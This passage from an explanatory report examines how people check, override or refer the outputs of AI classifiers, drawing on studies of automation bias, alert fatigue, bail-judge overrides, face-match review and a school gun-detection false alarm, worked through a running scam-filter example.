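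These participants changed 60% of the least accurate recommendations, those off by at least 26 percentile points, and 64% of the others. Their changes averaged 9.6 points for the least accurate recommendations and 11.3 for the rest. They would have done better to change nothing, since their final predictions were off by 18.0 points on average, compared with 17.4 in a group that could not make changes.

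The people checking the recommendations changed 63% of them, so they weren't approving everything without thought, but they couldn't tell which ones needed changing. They saw the same student profiles as the model and got no feedback, and a misleading profile will tend to mislead both the model and the person checking it. The pattern was much the same when the recommendations came from humans, so automation bias is not the main explanation.

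The task was to forecast a number, so the percentages don't apply to a yes-or-no classifier, but the difficulty probably does. The 6 scams that get past the wide filter may be the most convincing of the 60. If so, the clerk who spots half of all scams would spot fewer than 3 of these, however carefully she reads. To do better, she would need information the filter lacks, such as the fact that the supplier never sends invoices on a Sunday.

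Evidence from working organisations is mixed. Agudo and colleagues cite figures for RisCanvi, a system that estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials reportedly disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. Only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend, and officials don't see this precision figure when they use the system. Officials therefore seem to accept most of its ratings, but the 3.2% doesn't show how often they accept a wrong high-risk rating, because it covers every rating, including low-risk ratings that may well be correct.

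By contrast, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) found in a large field experiment that showing admissions officers a more favourable model score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. The officers, at a selective American university, saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application. The researchers built two models that were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants. For each of 19,545 applications, they chose at random which model's score to display. The result held even when the two models disagreed substantially.

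The officers also had essays, recommendation letters and knowledge of what the university wanted. The university meant the score only as a rough signal, for example to help officers decide what to read first. RisCanvi users instead start from the system's rating and either confirm or modify it, so accepting it takes a single click. This difference may matter more than expertise, although the two cases differ in too many ways to be sure. The admissions study also can't show whether the officers resisted errors, because an admissions decision has no agreed right answer. However, Lee and colleagues cite a study of a child-welfare hotline where workers were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

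### Which remedies worked, and what they cost

An organisation's cheapest remedy is to warn workers that the AI makes mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) used the tissue task again and varied what people read before they started. In the first of three experiments, each of 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. In the other two, some online participants read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table gives participants' error rates on the samples that the AI always got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two versions of the task.

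| | With the AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: no information | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| Experiment 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| Experiment 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| Experiment 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Experiment 3: warning, but never any AI | 4% | 6% |

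The first experiment gives some reason to tell staff a classifier's error rate, but much less reason to prefer "20% wrong" to "80% correct", because the difference between 13% and 20% could be due to chance. The only clear difference between groups was between "20% wrong" and no information, in the second half of the AI phase. The students given no information estimated the AI's error rate most accurately afterwards (22%, against an actual 17%), yet they copied its errors most often. Knowing roughly how often the AI failed evidently didn't help them judge when to check it.

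The evidence on the general warning is mixed. The same wording nearly halved the copied errors in the second experiment but made almost no difference in the third while the AI was on. After the AI was removed in the third experiment, unwarned participants differed significantly from people who had never used it. Warned participants did not differ significantly from either group. In both experiments, there was no reliable difference in how often people copied an AI that produced false positives and one that produced false negatives. Doctors who know what a missed disease can lead to might react differently.

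None of these warnings led people to reject much correct advice. The best evidence comes from the third experiment, where people working without the AI got 13% of one kind of sample wrong. With correct AI labels, the error rate on those samples was 3% for unwarned participants and 5% for warned ones, so the warning reduced the benefit only slightly. Most other samples were so easy that people could ignore the AI without making more errors. In a task where people need the help, a warning that makes them doubt the classifier could do much more harm.

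Asking people to decide before they see the output is a more demanding remedy, and the evidence for it is weak. In the criminal cases, 66% of the participants who judged first were right about the case where the AI was wrong. Once they had seen the AI's assessment and could change their answer, only 43% were right, which was not significantly better than the 34% among people who saw the assessment from the start. Practice without the AI didn't protect people in the tissue task either. In the third experiment of 2023, participants who began alone misclassified 7% of the problem samples at first and 37% once the AI was switched on.

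Deciding before seeing the AI's assessment can also mean missing useful help. In the two criminal cases where the AI was right, 63% of those who had already seen its assessment judged both correctly, compared with 35% of those who hadn't. A person who decided first and never changed their mind would avoid the AI's errors but lose that improvement.

The radiologists' pilot tried two changes to how the AI presented its results. In one session, a box marked the suspicious area on each flagged X-ray. The radiologists missed 21% of the cancers that the AI had failed to flag, compared with 33% without the box. They also caught more of the cancers it had flagged correctly, so the box doesn't seem to have made them reject good advice. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort on flagged X-rays and left more attention for the others. In another session, the radiologists believed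 that the AI's results would not be kept in the patient's file, and the rate of unnecessary scans for wrongly flagged patients fell from 86% to 80.5%. The pilot involved so few decisions that these improvements amount to two or three cases each, and the session with boxes always came last.

An explicit warning about bias can also make people less likely to trust a fair model, as it did in an experiment that Vicente and Matute cite. An office that warns its staff about a faulty scam filter therefore needs to withdraw the warning after fixing the filter. Otherwise, staff might answer scams that the filter correctly flagged.

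## Ignoring or overriding the output: correct warnings lost and errors caught

A clerk who ignores the scam filter can't copy its mistakes, but she also loses its correct warnings. With the wide filter, she would lose 54 correct flags a day to avoid 20 false alarms, which isn't worthwhile unless she is very good at spotting scams herself. When scams are rarer, most flags are wrong, and ignoring them may be sensible.

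### False alarms at a low base rate

The wide filter flags 90% of scams and wrongly flags 10% of legitimate emails. In the running example, 23% of emails are scams and 73% of the flags are right. If only 1% of emails were scams, 10,000 emails would include 100 scams and 9,900 legitimate emails. The filter would flag 90 of the scams and 990 of the legitimate emails, so only 90 of its 1,080 flags would be right, a precision of about 8%.

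Calculating with odds gives the same answer. Before the filter runs, the odds that an email is a scam are 1 to 99. A flag multiplies those odds by the recall divided by the false-alarm rate, here 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, so the odds that a flagged email is a scam are 9 to 99, or 1 to 11. For half of its flags to be right without catching fewer scams, the filter would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 10% to 0.9%.

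A clerk who opens the flagged emails will find, on average, 11 false alarms for each scam. About one in six runs of 20 flags will contain no scam. Psychologists call it the cry-wolf effect when earlier false alarms make people respond to an alarm less often or more slowly.

This response is partly reasonable, since a flag that is right 8% of the time deserves less trust than one that is right 73% of the time. But only 10 of the 8,920 unflagged emails are scams, so a flagged email is about 74 times as likely to be a scam as an unflagged one. A clerk who treats the two kinds of email alike ignores this difference. Deleting every flagged email would also be a mistake. It makes more sense for her to look more closely at flagged emails, if she has the time.

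### Alerts that nobody investigates

Security operations centres, the teams that watch a company's computers for intruders, face this problem on a large scale. Rapid7's *What is Alert Fatigue in the Security Operations Center (SOC)?* describes alert fatigue as analysts becoming desensitised when they receive too many alerts, many of them false or unimportant. The term covers two separate problems, since analysts may stop believing alerts or may have no time to check the ones they believe.

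Surveys from 2026 show that security teams leave many alerts unaddressed, though the share varies between surveys. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports on a study by the research firm Ponemon Institute, in which the average organisation had 4,330 alerts a day and investigated 37% of them. TechIntelPro's *Vectra AI 2026 Report Reveals Persistent Gap* (2026) covers a survey of 1,450 security staff and managers, who reported an average of 2,992 alerts a day, with 63% unaddressed. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* covers a survey of 250 professionals for the company Prophet Security, in which only 28% of alerts were unaddressed.

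Vectra AI, Prophet Security and Crogl (which paid for the Ponemon study) all sell security tools, so they stand to gain from reports that staff are overwhelmed. "Investigation" also can't mean the same thing in all the surveys. In the Ponemon study, seven people handled 4,330 alerts a day. To investigate 37% of them, each person would have to complete about 229 investigations a day, or one every two minutes, but Prophet Security's respondents reported an average of 75 minutes per investigation.

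Lack of time is a plausible explanation for much of the neglect. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a paper with another commercial sponsor, calculates that an organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts, working without breaks, to give each alert ten minutes. Prophet Security's respondents also blamed a lack of time or staff. None of these figures demonstrates a cry-wolf effect, in which analysts learn to disbelieve alerts, because the analysts may not have had time to open them. To demonstrate the effect, a researcher would have to show that the same alert gets a weaker response after a run of false ones.

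Two in five respondents to Prophet Security's survey said they had switched off a detection rule, or considered doing so, because they couldn't keep up with its alerts. Switching off a rule saves more time than ignoring its alerts, but it removes true alarms as well as false ones and leaves no record of what the team missed.

In the same survey, 60% said that an alert nobody investigated had later become a serious incident. That figure is a share of organisations, not of alerts. A team that gets 500 alerts a day and ignores 28% of them ignores about 51,000 a year, and only one of those has to become a serious incident for the team to answer "yes". *One Missed Threat Per Week* (The Hacker News, 2026), which is based on a vendor's analysis of 25 million alerts, reports that the average organisation had about 450,000 alerts a year and that the ones it never investigated included about 54 real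 threats. (The article presents 54 as 1% of 450,000, which would be 4,500, so the percentage must apply to some smaller group of alerts.) An analyst who dismissed low-priority alerts at such a company would be right nearly every time but would still miss about one real threat a week.

In late 2013, thieves broke into the network of the American retailer Target and copied the details of about 40 million payment cards from its tills. Staff of a US Senate committee concluded the following year that Target appeared to have missed several automatic warnings about the thieves' software. Target said its security team had looked at the activity and decided that it needed no immediate follow-up. If so, the team overrode a true alarm rather than ignoring it. Target later put its expenses from the breach at about $290 million, or roughly $200 million after insurance. A quick response to the warnings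 might have prevented all of that cost or only part of it.

### Algorithm aversion

Lee and colleagues summarise research on algorithm aversion, in which people discount a program's forecasts after seeing it make a mistake, even though it still outperforms the human alternative. Other experiments found the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, in which lay people give more weight to advice from a program than to equivalent advice from a person.

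Algorithm aversion and the cry-wolf effect can look the same to an observer, because in both cases a worker has seen the program make errors and stopped acting on its warnings. Whether this is aversion or a reasonable loss of trust depends on how well the worker does without the program. The clerk from earlier, for example, spots half of all scams and wrongly deletes 5% of legitimate mail when she works alone, so those are the rates to compare with the wide filter's.

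| | Errors if she accepts every output | Errors if she ignores the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 260 emails, 60 of them scams | 26 | 40 |
| 10,000 emails, 100 of them scams | 1,000 | 545 |

In the first office, if she stops using the filter because it once flagged an important client, she makes 14 more errors a day, and "aversion" fairly describes her decision. In the second office, she nearly halves her errors by ignoring the filter. But she would also answer 50 scams instead of 10, so ignoring it is better only if answering a scam isn't much worse than deleting a real email.

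Decisions that match a program's output don't prove that people used it. In the admissions experiment by Lee and colleagues, applicants with higher displayed scores were more likely to get in. But when the two randomly assigned models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the admission rate by only 0.42 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The officers had probably judged applicants from their grades and essays much as the models scored them.

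This result doesn't settle whether the officers ignored the scores or gave them a little weight. Given the margin of error, the effect could be anywhere from about −0.2 to +1.1 percentage points. Only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so an effect at the top of that range would increase an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

### How selective an override has to be

A worker's overrides have to correct more errors than they introduce, and how selective this requires her to be depends on the classifier's accuracy. If every error counts equally, her overrides reduce the total only when

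share of wrong outputs overridden ÷ share of correct outputs overridden > accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy)

In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, the AI was right 75% of the time, so participants had to override wrong outputs at more than three times the rate of correct ones to catch more errors than they lost correct answers. They overrode 39% of wrong outputs and 28% of correct ones, a ratio of 1.4.

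As the classifier improves, workers have to be more selective for their overrides to reduce errors. The wide scam filter is right on 90% of emails, so a clerk has to override its mistakes at more than 9 times the rate at which she overrides its correct outputs. If she overrides 5% of its 234 correct outputs, she introduces about 12 errors a day and has to catch 45% of its 26 mistakes to break even. A worker with modest skill might therefore reduce errors with a poor classifier but add them with a good one, even if she behaves the same way with both.

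### Bail judges who override an algorithm

Outside the laboratory, the most detailed evidence comes from American bail judges, who decide whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail until trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, using 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date and of being arrested again. It recommended detaining the roughly 16% of defendants with the highest risk of a new arrest. The judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of those to release.

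It is hard to tell which of these overrides were right. A court learns whether a defendant turns up for trial and avoids rearrest only if the judge releases him, so when a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out how he would have behaved. Judges also differ in leniency. One who releases more people than the algorithm recommends may agree with it completely about who is riskiest but accept more risk.

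Angelova and colleagues accounted for differences in leniency by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared the misconduct rate among those defendants with what it would have been if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. The misconduct rate is the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again.

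Judges had detained some of those low-scoring defendants, so the data could not show whether they would have misbehaved if released. To estimate this, the researchers used the court's rota, which matched judges and defendants more or less at random within a given shift. Every judge therefore saw a similar mix of people, but some judges released far more of them than others. Suppose that judges who released 80% of the low-scoring group saw 12% of them misbehave, and judges who released 90% saw 13%. A straight line through those two invented points reaches 14% at a release rate of 100%, which is the estimated misconduct rate if everyone in the group had been released. The researchers fitted such a line through the results of all 62 judges, then repeated the exercise for a range of risk scores.

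At the same release rate, the judges' decisions led to a defendant misconduct rate that was, on average, 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. The 69% estimate has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share might be below half.

The averages show how experienced judges can do worse than chance. If the court had released everybody, or released people at random, an estimated 14.7% of those released would have misbehaved. Among the people the judges actually released, the rate was 15.9%, so the defendants they kept in jail seem to have been safer, on average, than the ones they let go. However, the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of 1 percentage point, so this gap alone could be noise.

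The findings depend heavily on the random assignment. Without it, the researchers could say only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm, depending on how the detained defendants would have behaved if released. With random assignment, the result is fairly stable. At least 87% of judges still did worse when the researchers extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for any behaviour among the remaining defendants. The share was 91% when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, since judges may have cared more about violent crime than about missed court dates. The 2023 version was a working paper without peer review, and Angelova and colleagues report the same 90% and 10% in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

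The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, which is the best argument for letting people override one. The better and worse judges overrode at similar rates and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, so a manager who monitored only the number of overrides couldn't tell them apart. Experience, sex, race and political affiliation didn't predict performance either. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group (standard error 12 points).

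The difference seems to lie in how the judges used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and the worse ones to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also gave too much weight to weak signs of risk, such as an address in another state. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants, but misconduct did not detectably fall.

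Judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise. An organisation could in principle use such records to decide whose overrides to allow, but in this study the estimates for most individual judges were too imprecise for that, even with hundreds of cases each.

Other courts may not follow the same pattern. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk scores in criminal justice and found frequent overrides but little evidence on when they help. They concluded that the scores have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions. Overrides can also change who suffers from the errors. Lee and colleagues cite research in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania reduced the gap between Black and white children to 9%, from the 20% that the algorithm alone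 would have produced. In other research they cite, judges in Kentucky widened a racial gap because they were more likely to override the default and set harsher bail when the defendant was Black.

### Knowing something the program doesn't

In Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), a retailer of replacement car parts let its merchants override the recommendations of a data-driven tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. The overrides increased profits on products whose sales were still growing, but reduced profits on mature and declining products.

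*Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) points out that growing products have little sales history, which probably explains the split. A tool that learns from past sales has little data on a new part, while a merchant may know which cars are becoming popular. For an old part, the tool has years of data, and the merchant's hunches mostly add noise. By the same reasoning, a clerk has a better case for overriding the scam filter when a new kind of fraud appears than when she sees a familiar one, such as a fake parcel notice.

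The experiment covers one retailer, and its tool advised on products rather than sorting cases into two groups, so the 5.77% doesn't apply to a scam filter. But overriding was also associated with worse results in the bail study and in a hiring study that Angelova and colleagues cite, in which managers who often overrode the recommendations ended up with worse hires.

A worker who knows something useful doesn't have to override the AI. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* cites researchers who used people's knowledge to improve an AI's predictions of how long surgery will take, even though people's own predictions were less accurate. In the insurance office, the clerk could report that a supplier has changed banks and let the filter take this into account, instead of deciding alone how much it matters.

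### Counting the same evidence twice

A worker gains less from a classifier that relies on the same evidence as she does. Suppose a clerk suspects an email because its link leads to an odd address, and the filter flags it for the same reason. If she treats the flag as separate evidence of fraud, she counts the odd address twice and becomes surer than she should be, an error economists call correlation neglect.

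The used-car participants who saw separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications, may have made this mistake. Both verdicts came from the same AI model. When the verdicts agreed, participants followed the overall advice more often, although it was no more likely to be right than when the verdicts conflicted. Seeing a conflict did not change participants' decisions.

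*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of the problem, in which a worker and an AI each have evidence about a yes-or-no question. The strength of each one's evidence is a number, positive if it favours "yes" and negative if it favours "no". The worker multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and answers "yes" if the total is above zero. If she and the AI are equally well informed, the ideal weight on each number is 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that she already has. Both weights fall from 1 with no overlap to a half with complete overlap, because the two numbers then repeat the same evidence.

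A worker who neglects the overlap gives her own evidence a weight of 1 and the AI's a weight of β, which represents her trust in it. A weak AI can then make her less accurate than she would be alone once the overlap exceeds 1 − β/2, which is a half when β is 1. Trusting the AI less limits the harm by raising this threshold, although she still double counts the overlap.

The damage is small in any case. Suppose a worker is right 76.0% of the time by herself, and the AI has half as much evidence as she does, 90% of which she already has. By the model's formula, she would be right 75.3% of the time if she trusted the AI fully and neglected the overlap, and 76.1% of the time if she gave it about a quarter of that weight.

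Distrust can do more harm when the AI is strong and has information that people lack. Kong and colleagues estimated trust from an existing experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with help from one of two chatbots. The help raised accuracy from 61% to 82%, but people gave the AI's information only 0.285 of its ideal weight (margin of error 0.25 to 0.32). People helped by the stronger chatbot, GPT-4o, answered 85% of questions correctly, while GPT-4o alone answered 88% correctly.

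Low trust did not protect these people. With trust at 0.285, the model predicts harm only if the overlap exceeds 86%, and the estimated overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for the weaker chatbot, Llama-3.1-8b. The data also ruled out the assumption that people neglect overlap completely. The protective effect of distrust therefore applies only to a hypothetical worker, and an organisation that wanted to rely on it would first have to show that its classifier mostly repeats what its staff already know.

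More trust in the AI would not have helped everyone, however. The researchers simulated a rule that chose between the person's answer and the AI's whenever they differed, based on the person's confidence and the AI's usual accuracy on that question. With GPT-4o, the rule sided with the AI in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for real people, and raised accuracy by 2.6 points. With Llama-3.1-8b, it did 1.4 points worse than the people. Kong and colleagues attribute this to people being able to read the chatbot's answer and judge its reasoning, which helped them decide when to reject it. The rule couldn't use that information. A clerk whose scam filter shows only a red banner also has much less reasoning to judge.

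## Referring the case: what a second reviewer repairs and misses

A clerk who doubts a flag but isn't sure enough to override it can pass the email to a colleague. This helps only if she notices that the email is worth referring and sends enough for the colleague to judge it by, which might be the email alone or might include the filter's warning and her own opinion. The colleague also needs the knowledge and authority to decide, and has to do so in time to matter. The decision then has to reach everyone who is acting on the original flag.

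People often disagree about who should decide. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, describes how companies considered handling AI warnings that a machine is about to fail. Managers at one company wanted a few "key users" to authorise every postponed repair, partly because they feared that staff would tamper with the warning thresholds to save themselves work. Interviewees objected that key users might have too many cases, know too little about each machine, and decide out of mistrust. The alternative was to let the people who run and repair the machines settle doubtful warnings together, which uses their knowledge but gives managers less control. These were opinions about plans, so they don't show which arrangement leads to fewer mistakes.

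### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

A referral can fail even when the reviewer makes the right decision. The public schools of Baltimore County, Maryland, use a program called Omnilert to look for guns in images from thousands of cameras. Under the district's rules, its central safety office reviews each alert. If the office validates the alert, it notifies the police, and if it cancels it, nobody takes further action. Principals also receive the alerts, but only for their information.

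On the evening of 20 October 2025, the program flagged a 16-year-old outside Kenwood High School who had a bag of Doritos. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police department official review the alert and cancel it |
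| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 | The first police officer arrives |

Police then detained four students at gunpoint and found no weapon.

People had reviewed the image twice by 7:06. According to The Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*, Omnilert's staff looked at it first, thought it closely resembled a gun, and forwarded it to the district. The district's reviewers corrected that mistake within about two minutes, but the principal didn't know they had.

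Maryland's Inspector General for Education later investigated. The Banner reported that the principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. According to the inspector's report, someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the text announcing the cancellation. The principal said she had tried to contact the safety staff and had noticed the cancellation only after speaking to the police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

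The alert also changed form as people passed it on. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* reports on a lawsuit that four students filed in November 2026, on which no court has yet ruled. According to their complaint, the principal sent a screenshot to the school's police officer, who forwarded it to the police. A screenshot can't show that someone has cancelled the alert. The district's timeline describes the officers as responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, which sounds like new information from a witness. Ten people in the police department had received the original alert, and the complaint says the cancellation went to all its recipients. Evidently nobody connected the cancellation with the new report in time.

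News reports differ on the order of events. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* places the cancellation after the search. The district's timeline and the complaint both place it before the police set out, even though the district and the plaintiffs have opposing interests.

The inspector recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff view them in the Omnilert app instead of in text messages, and hold training twice a year. Omnilert said in TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026) that a cancelled alert needs to stay cancelled. The district could go further and withhold each alert from principals until its safety office has validated it. That would probably have prevented the Kenwood search, but with a real gun it would delay the school's warning by a minute or two.

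How often that minute would matter depends on how many alerts are real. The Banner reports that fewer than 1% of the district's thousands of alerts since 2023 required a call to the police. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* restates this as 99% of alerts being false positives, but an alert can be correct without requiring a call, for example if it flags the gun on a police officer's belt.

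### Why reviewing flags cannot recover missed cases

A reviewer who sees only flagged cases cannot correct a classifier's misses. The system at Kenwood raised an alert that someone could cancel, but CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* reports that the same system failed to detect a hidden gun before a deadly shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025.

Two multiplications show how this limits referral. If a colleague reviews every flag and nothing else, then:

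final recall = classifier's recall × share of correct flags the colleague confirms

final false-alarm rate = classifier's false-alarm rate × share of wrong flags the colleague confirms

Neither share can exceed 1, so review can reduce false alarms but cannot raise recall. With the wide scam filter and the colleague from the earlier example, recall falls from 90% to 90% × 95% = 85.5%, and the false-alarm rate falls from 10% to 10% × 10% = 1%. Recall would stay at 90% even if she made no mistakes, because the filter misses 6 of the 60 scams and she never sees them.

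To catch those 6 scams, the office needs a way to refer unflagged emails. In a maintenance process Herrmann describes, either the sensors or the machine's operator can raise a suspicion, and both lead to the same check. If the clerk still reads her unflagged mail, at the detection rates used earlier she would refer 3 of the missed scams and 9 legitimate emails. The colleague would confirm nearly all 3 scams and wrongly delete about one of the 9 legitimate emails. If the colleague also reviews all the flags, the office would answer about 6 scams a day and delete 3 legitimate emails. If the office accepted every output instead, it would answer the same number of scams but delete 20 legitimate emails.

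That result assumes the missed scams are no harder to spot than the others and that there is some visible sign of the problem. The gun at Antioch was hidden, so a person watching the same cameras might have missed it too.

### Reviewers who check face matches

Reviewers often get harder cases than average because the classifier has already decided the easy ones. For example, a face-recognition program scores how similar two photographs are and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches, but the people in those that remain look more alike.

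Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, measured how this affects the people who check the matches. They ran four commercial algorithms on good-quality photographs of about 2,100 people and selected pairs of different people that each algorithm would wrongly match. Pairs in the lower of two security ranges would pass a threshold that wrongly matches 1 in 1,000 pairs of strangers, but not one that wrongly matches 1 in 10,000. Those in the higher range would pass at 1 in 100,000 but not at 1 in a million. The researchers took the highest-scoring pairs in each range, so reviewers saw some of the hardest cases.

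The researchers recruited 801 people with no training in comparing faces. Each judged 12 pairs, 9 of different people and 3 of the same person, on a seven-point scale from certain that the people were different to certain that they were the same. They counted "not sure" as "different". The reviewers never saw the algorithm's decision.

| Security range | Wrong matches the reviewers accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
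|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 8.5% | 1.81 | 0.46 |
| Higher | 21% | 1.24 | 0.18 |

Reviewers rejected 91.5% of the wrong matches in the lower range and 79% in the higher one, so their error rate more than doubled. (The paper's discussion says that detection rates dropped by more than half, which these results contradict.) The simpler explanation is that the pairs in the higher range were harder to tell apart. The fall in the criterion doesn't necessarily mean that people became less strict with them, because the hit rate for both ranges comes from the same 3 genuine pairs per person, so a higher false-alarm rate automatically lowers both d′ and c.

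Despite these results, a stricter threshold still produces far fewer errors overall than a looser one. In a million comparisons of different people, about 900 would fall in the lower range and 9 in the higher one. At the measured error rates, reviewers would accept about 77 of the 900 and 2 of the 9. But an organisation that tested its reviewers on easy pairs would expect them to catch more of the errors that remain under the stricter threshold than they do.

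Reviewers were worse at confirming correct matches. They recognised only 67% of the genuine pairs, all of which had scored above the strictest threshold. Suppose an algorithm declares 100 matches, 90 of them genuine, and the 10 wrong ones are as hard to judge as those in the higher range. Reviewers like these would reject 8 of the 10 wrong matches and 30 of the 90 genuine ones, raising precision from 90% to 97%. Police who followed their decisions would pursue fewer innocent people but also drop more good leads.

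The 67% may be unusually low. The researchers chose the matching pairs that scored lowest among those above the threshold, and seeing three times as many mismatched pairs as matching ones may have led participants to expect a difference. Trained examiners would probably do better on both kinds of pair. However, the photographs were clearer than most that police or border staff work with.

Edakoth and colleagues also found that four algorithms of similar accuracy made errors that differed in how hard they were for reviewers to catch. In the higher range, reviewers' sensitivity varied from 1.06 to 1.44 depending on the algorithm. Knowing which algorithm's mistakes people can catch would be useful, but each of these figures comes from only three pairs of faces. A few especially close lookalikes, included by chance, could account for much of the difference, and showing the same pairs to more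 reviewers wouldn't rule that out.

### Independent and informed second opinions

Reviewers in the face study gave independent opinions because they didn't know what the algorithm had decided, but a reviewer at work usually does. The colleague in the insurance office sees the filter's red banner, and perhaps a note from the clerk saying it looks like a scam.

A reviewer who sees an earlier verdict adds less if she sometimes adopts it instead of judging for herself. Suppose the colleague agrees with the filter on half of the 74 flagged emails and judges the other half as well as before. She would release 9 of the 20 legitimate emails instead of 18, but she would wrongly clear only 1.4 scams instead of 2.7, because deferring to the filter does no harm when it is right. Informed review therefore corrects fewer errors but also introduces fewer, and whether it is better than blind review depends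 partly on whether the reviewer is more accurate than the verdict she is checking.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two arrangements with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight recorded their own diagnosis before seeing the output, and could then revise it. When the AI reported a finding, the first group agreed 71% of the time, compared with 65% for the second.

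The table shows how often they were right about the findings on which radiologists disagree least, where the correct answer is most reliable.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the verdict from the start | 96% | 62% |
| Judged first | 94% | 66% |

The pattern would fit people leaning towards a verdict they have already seen, but with so few radiologists the gaps could easily be due to chance. Across all findings, the two groups were about equally accurate (91% and 90%). The AI alone was right 94% of the time, so neither group would have gained from ignoring it.

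The radiologists made their diagnoses before seeing the AI's, which kept their judgments independent, but they then made little use of the AI. They changed 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, and kept their own in about 95% of the cases where theirs differed from the AI's. An organisation that pays for two independent opinions needs a rule for what happens when they differ, because otherwise whoever decides last keeps their own answer. The organisation could send disagreements to another reviewer, or ask radiologists for written reasons when they reject a high-confidence AI result on a serious finding.

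The AI's verdict also affected which cases the radiologists would have referred. For each finding, they could say that they would want a colleague's opinion in their daily work. When radiologists saw a problem that the AI hadn't reported, those who had its verdict from the start wanted a colleague's opinion in 11% of cases, and those who judged first wanted one in 6%. For findings that needed immediate care, the figures were 22% and 9%. When both the radiologist and the AI reported a finding, those who had the verdict from the start wanted a colleague's opinion less often, in 1% of cases compared with 3%.

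Seeing the AI's verdict early therefore seems to have steered referrals towards cases where the radiologist and the AI disagreed. This is useful when one of them is right, but when both make the same mistake, their agreement makes a referral less likely. One participant said the AI could help when "on the fence about a finding instead of asking a colleague", which saves the colleague's time but removes the chance of an independent check. The requests were hypothetical, though, and some radiologists never made any, so the study can't show whether a colleague would have corrected the errors.

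Judging first didn't measurably slow the radiologists down. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, though individuals ranged from just over one minute to more than six.

### Queues and delays

A referral takes up a reviewer's time even when the classifier was right. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* describes a different weapons detector, Evolv, at the entrances of 27 Baltimore city high schools. It screens about 14,000 entries each morning, and roughly 30% set off an alert, nearly always because of items such as laptops or drink cans. That is about 4,200 alerts, or 156 per school. If each check took 30 seconds, the alerts would take staff at each school 78 minutes every morning. School officials said the system had found no weapons in the previous school year and one BB gun in the current one, although they credited it with deterring students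 from bringing weapons.

Waiting time grows faster than the number of referrals. If λ emails arrive each hour and the colleague can check μ an hour, the standard formula for a single queue gives the average wait before she starts on an email:

average wait = λ ÷ [μ × (μ − λ)] hours

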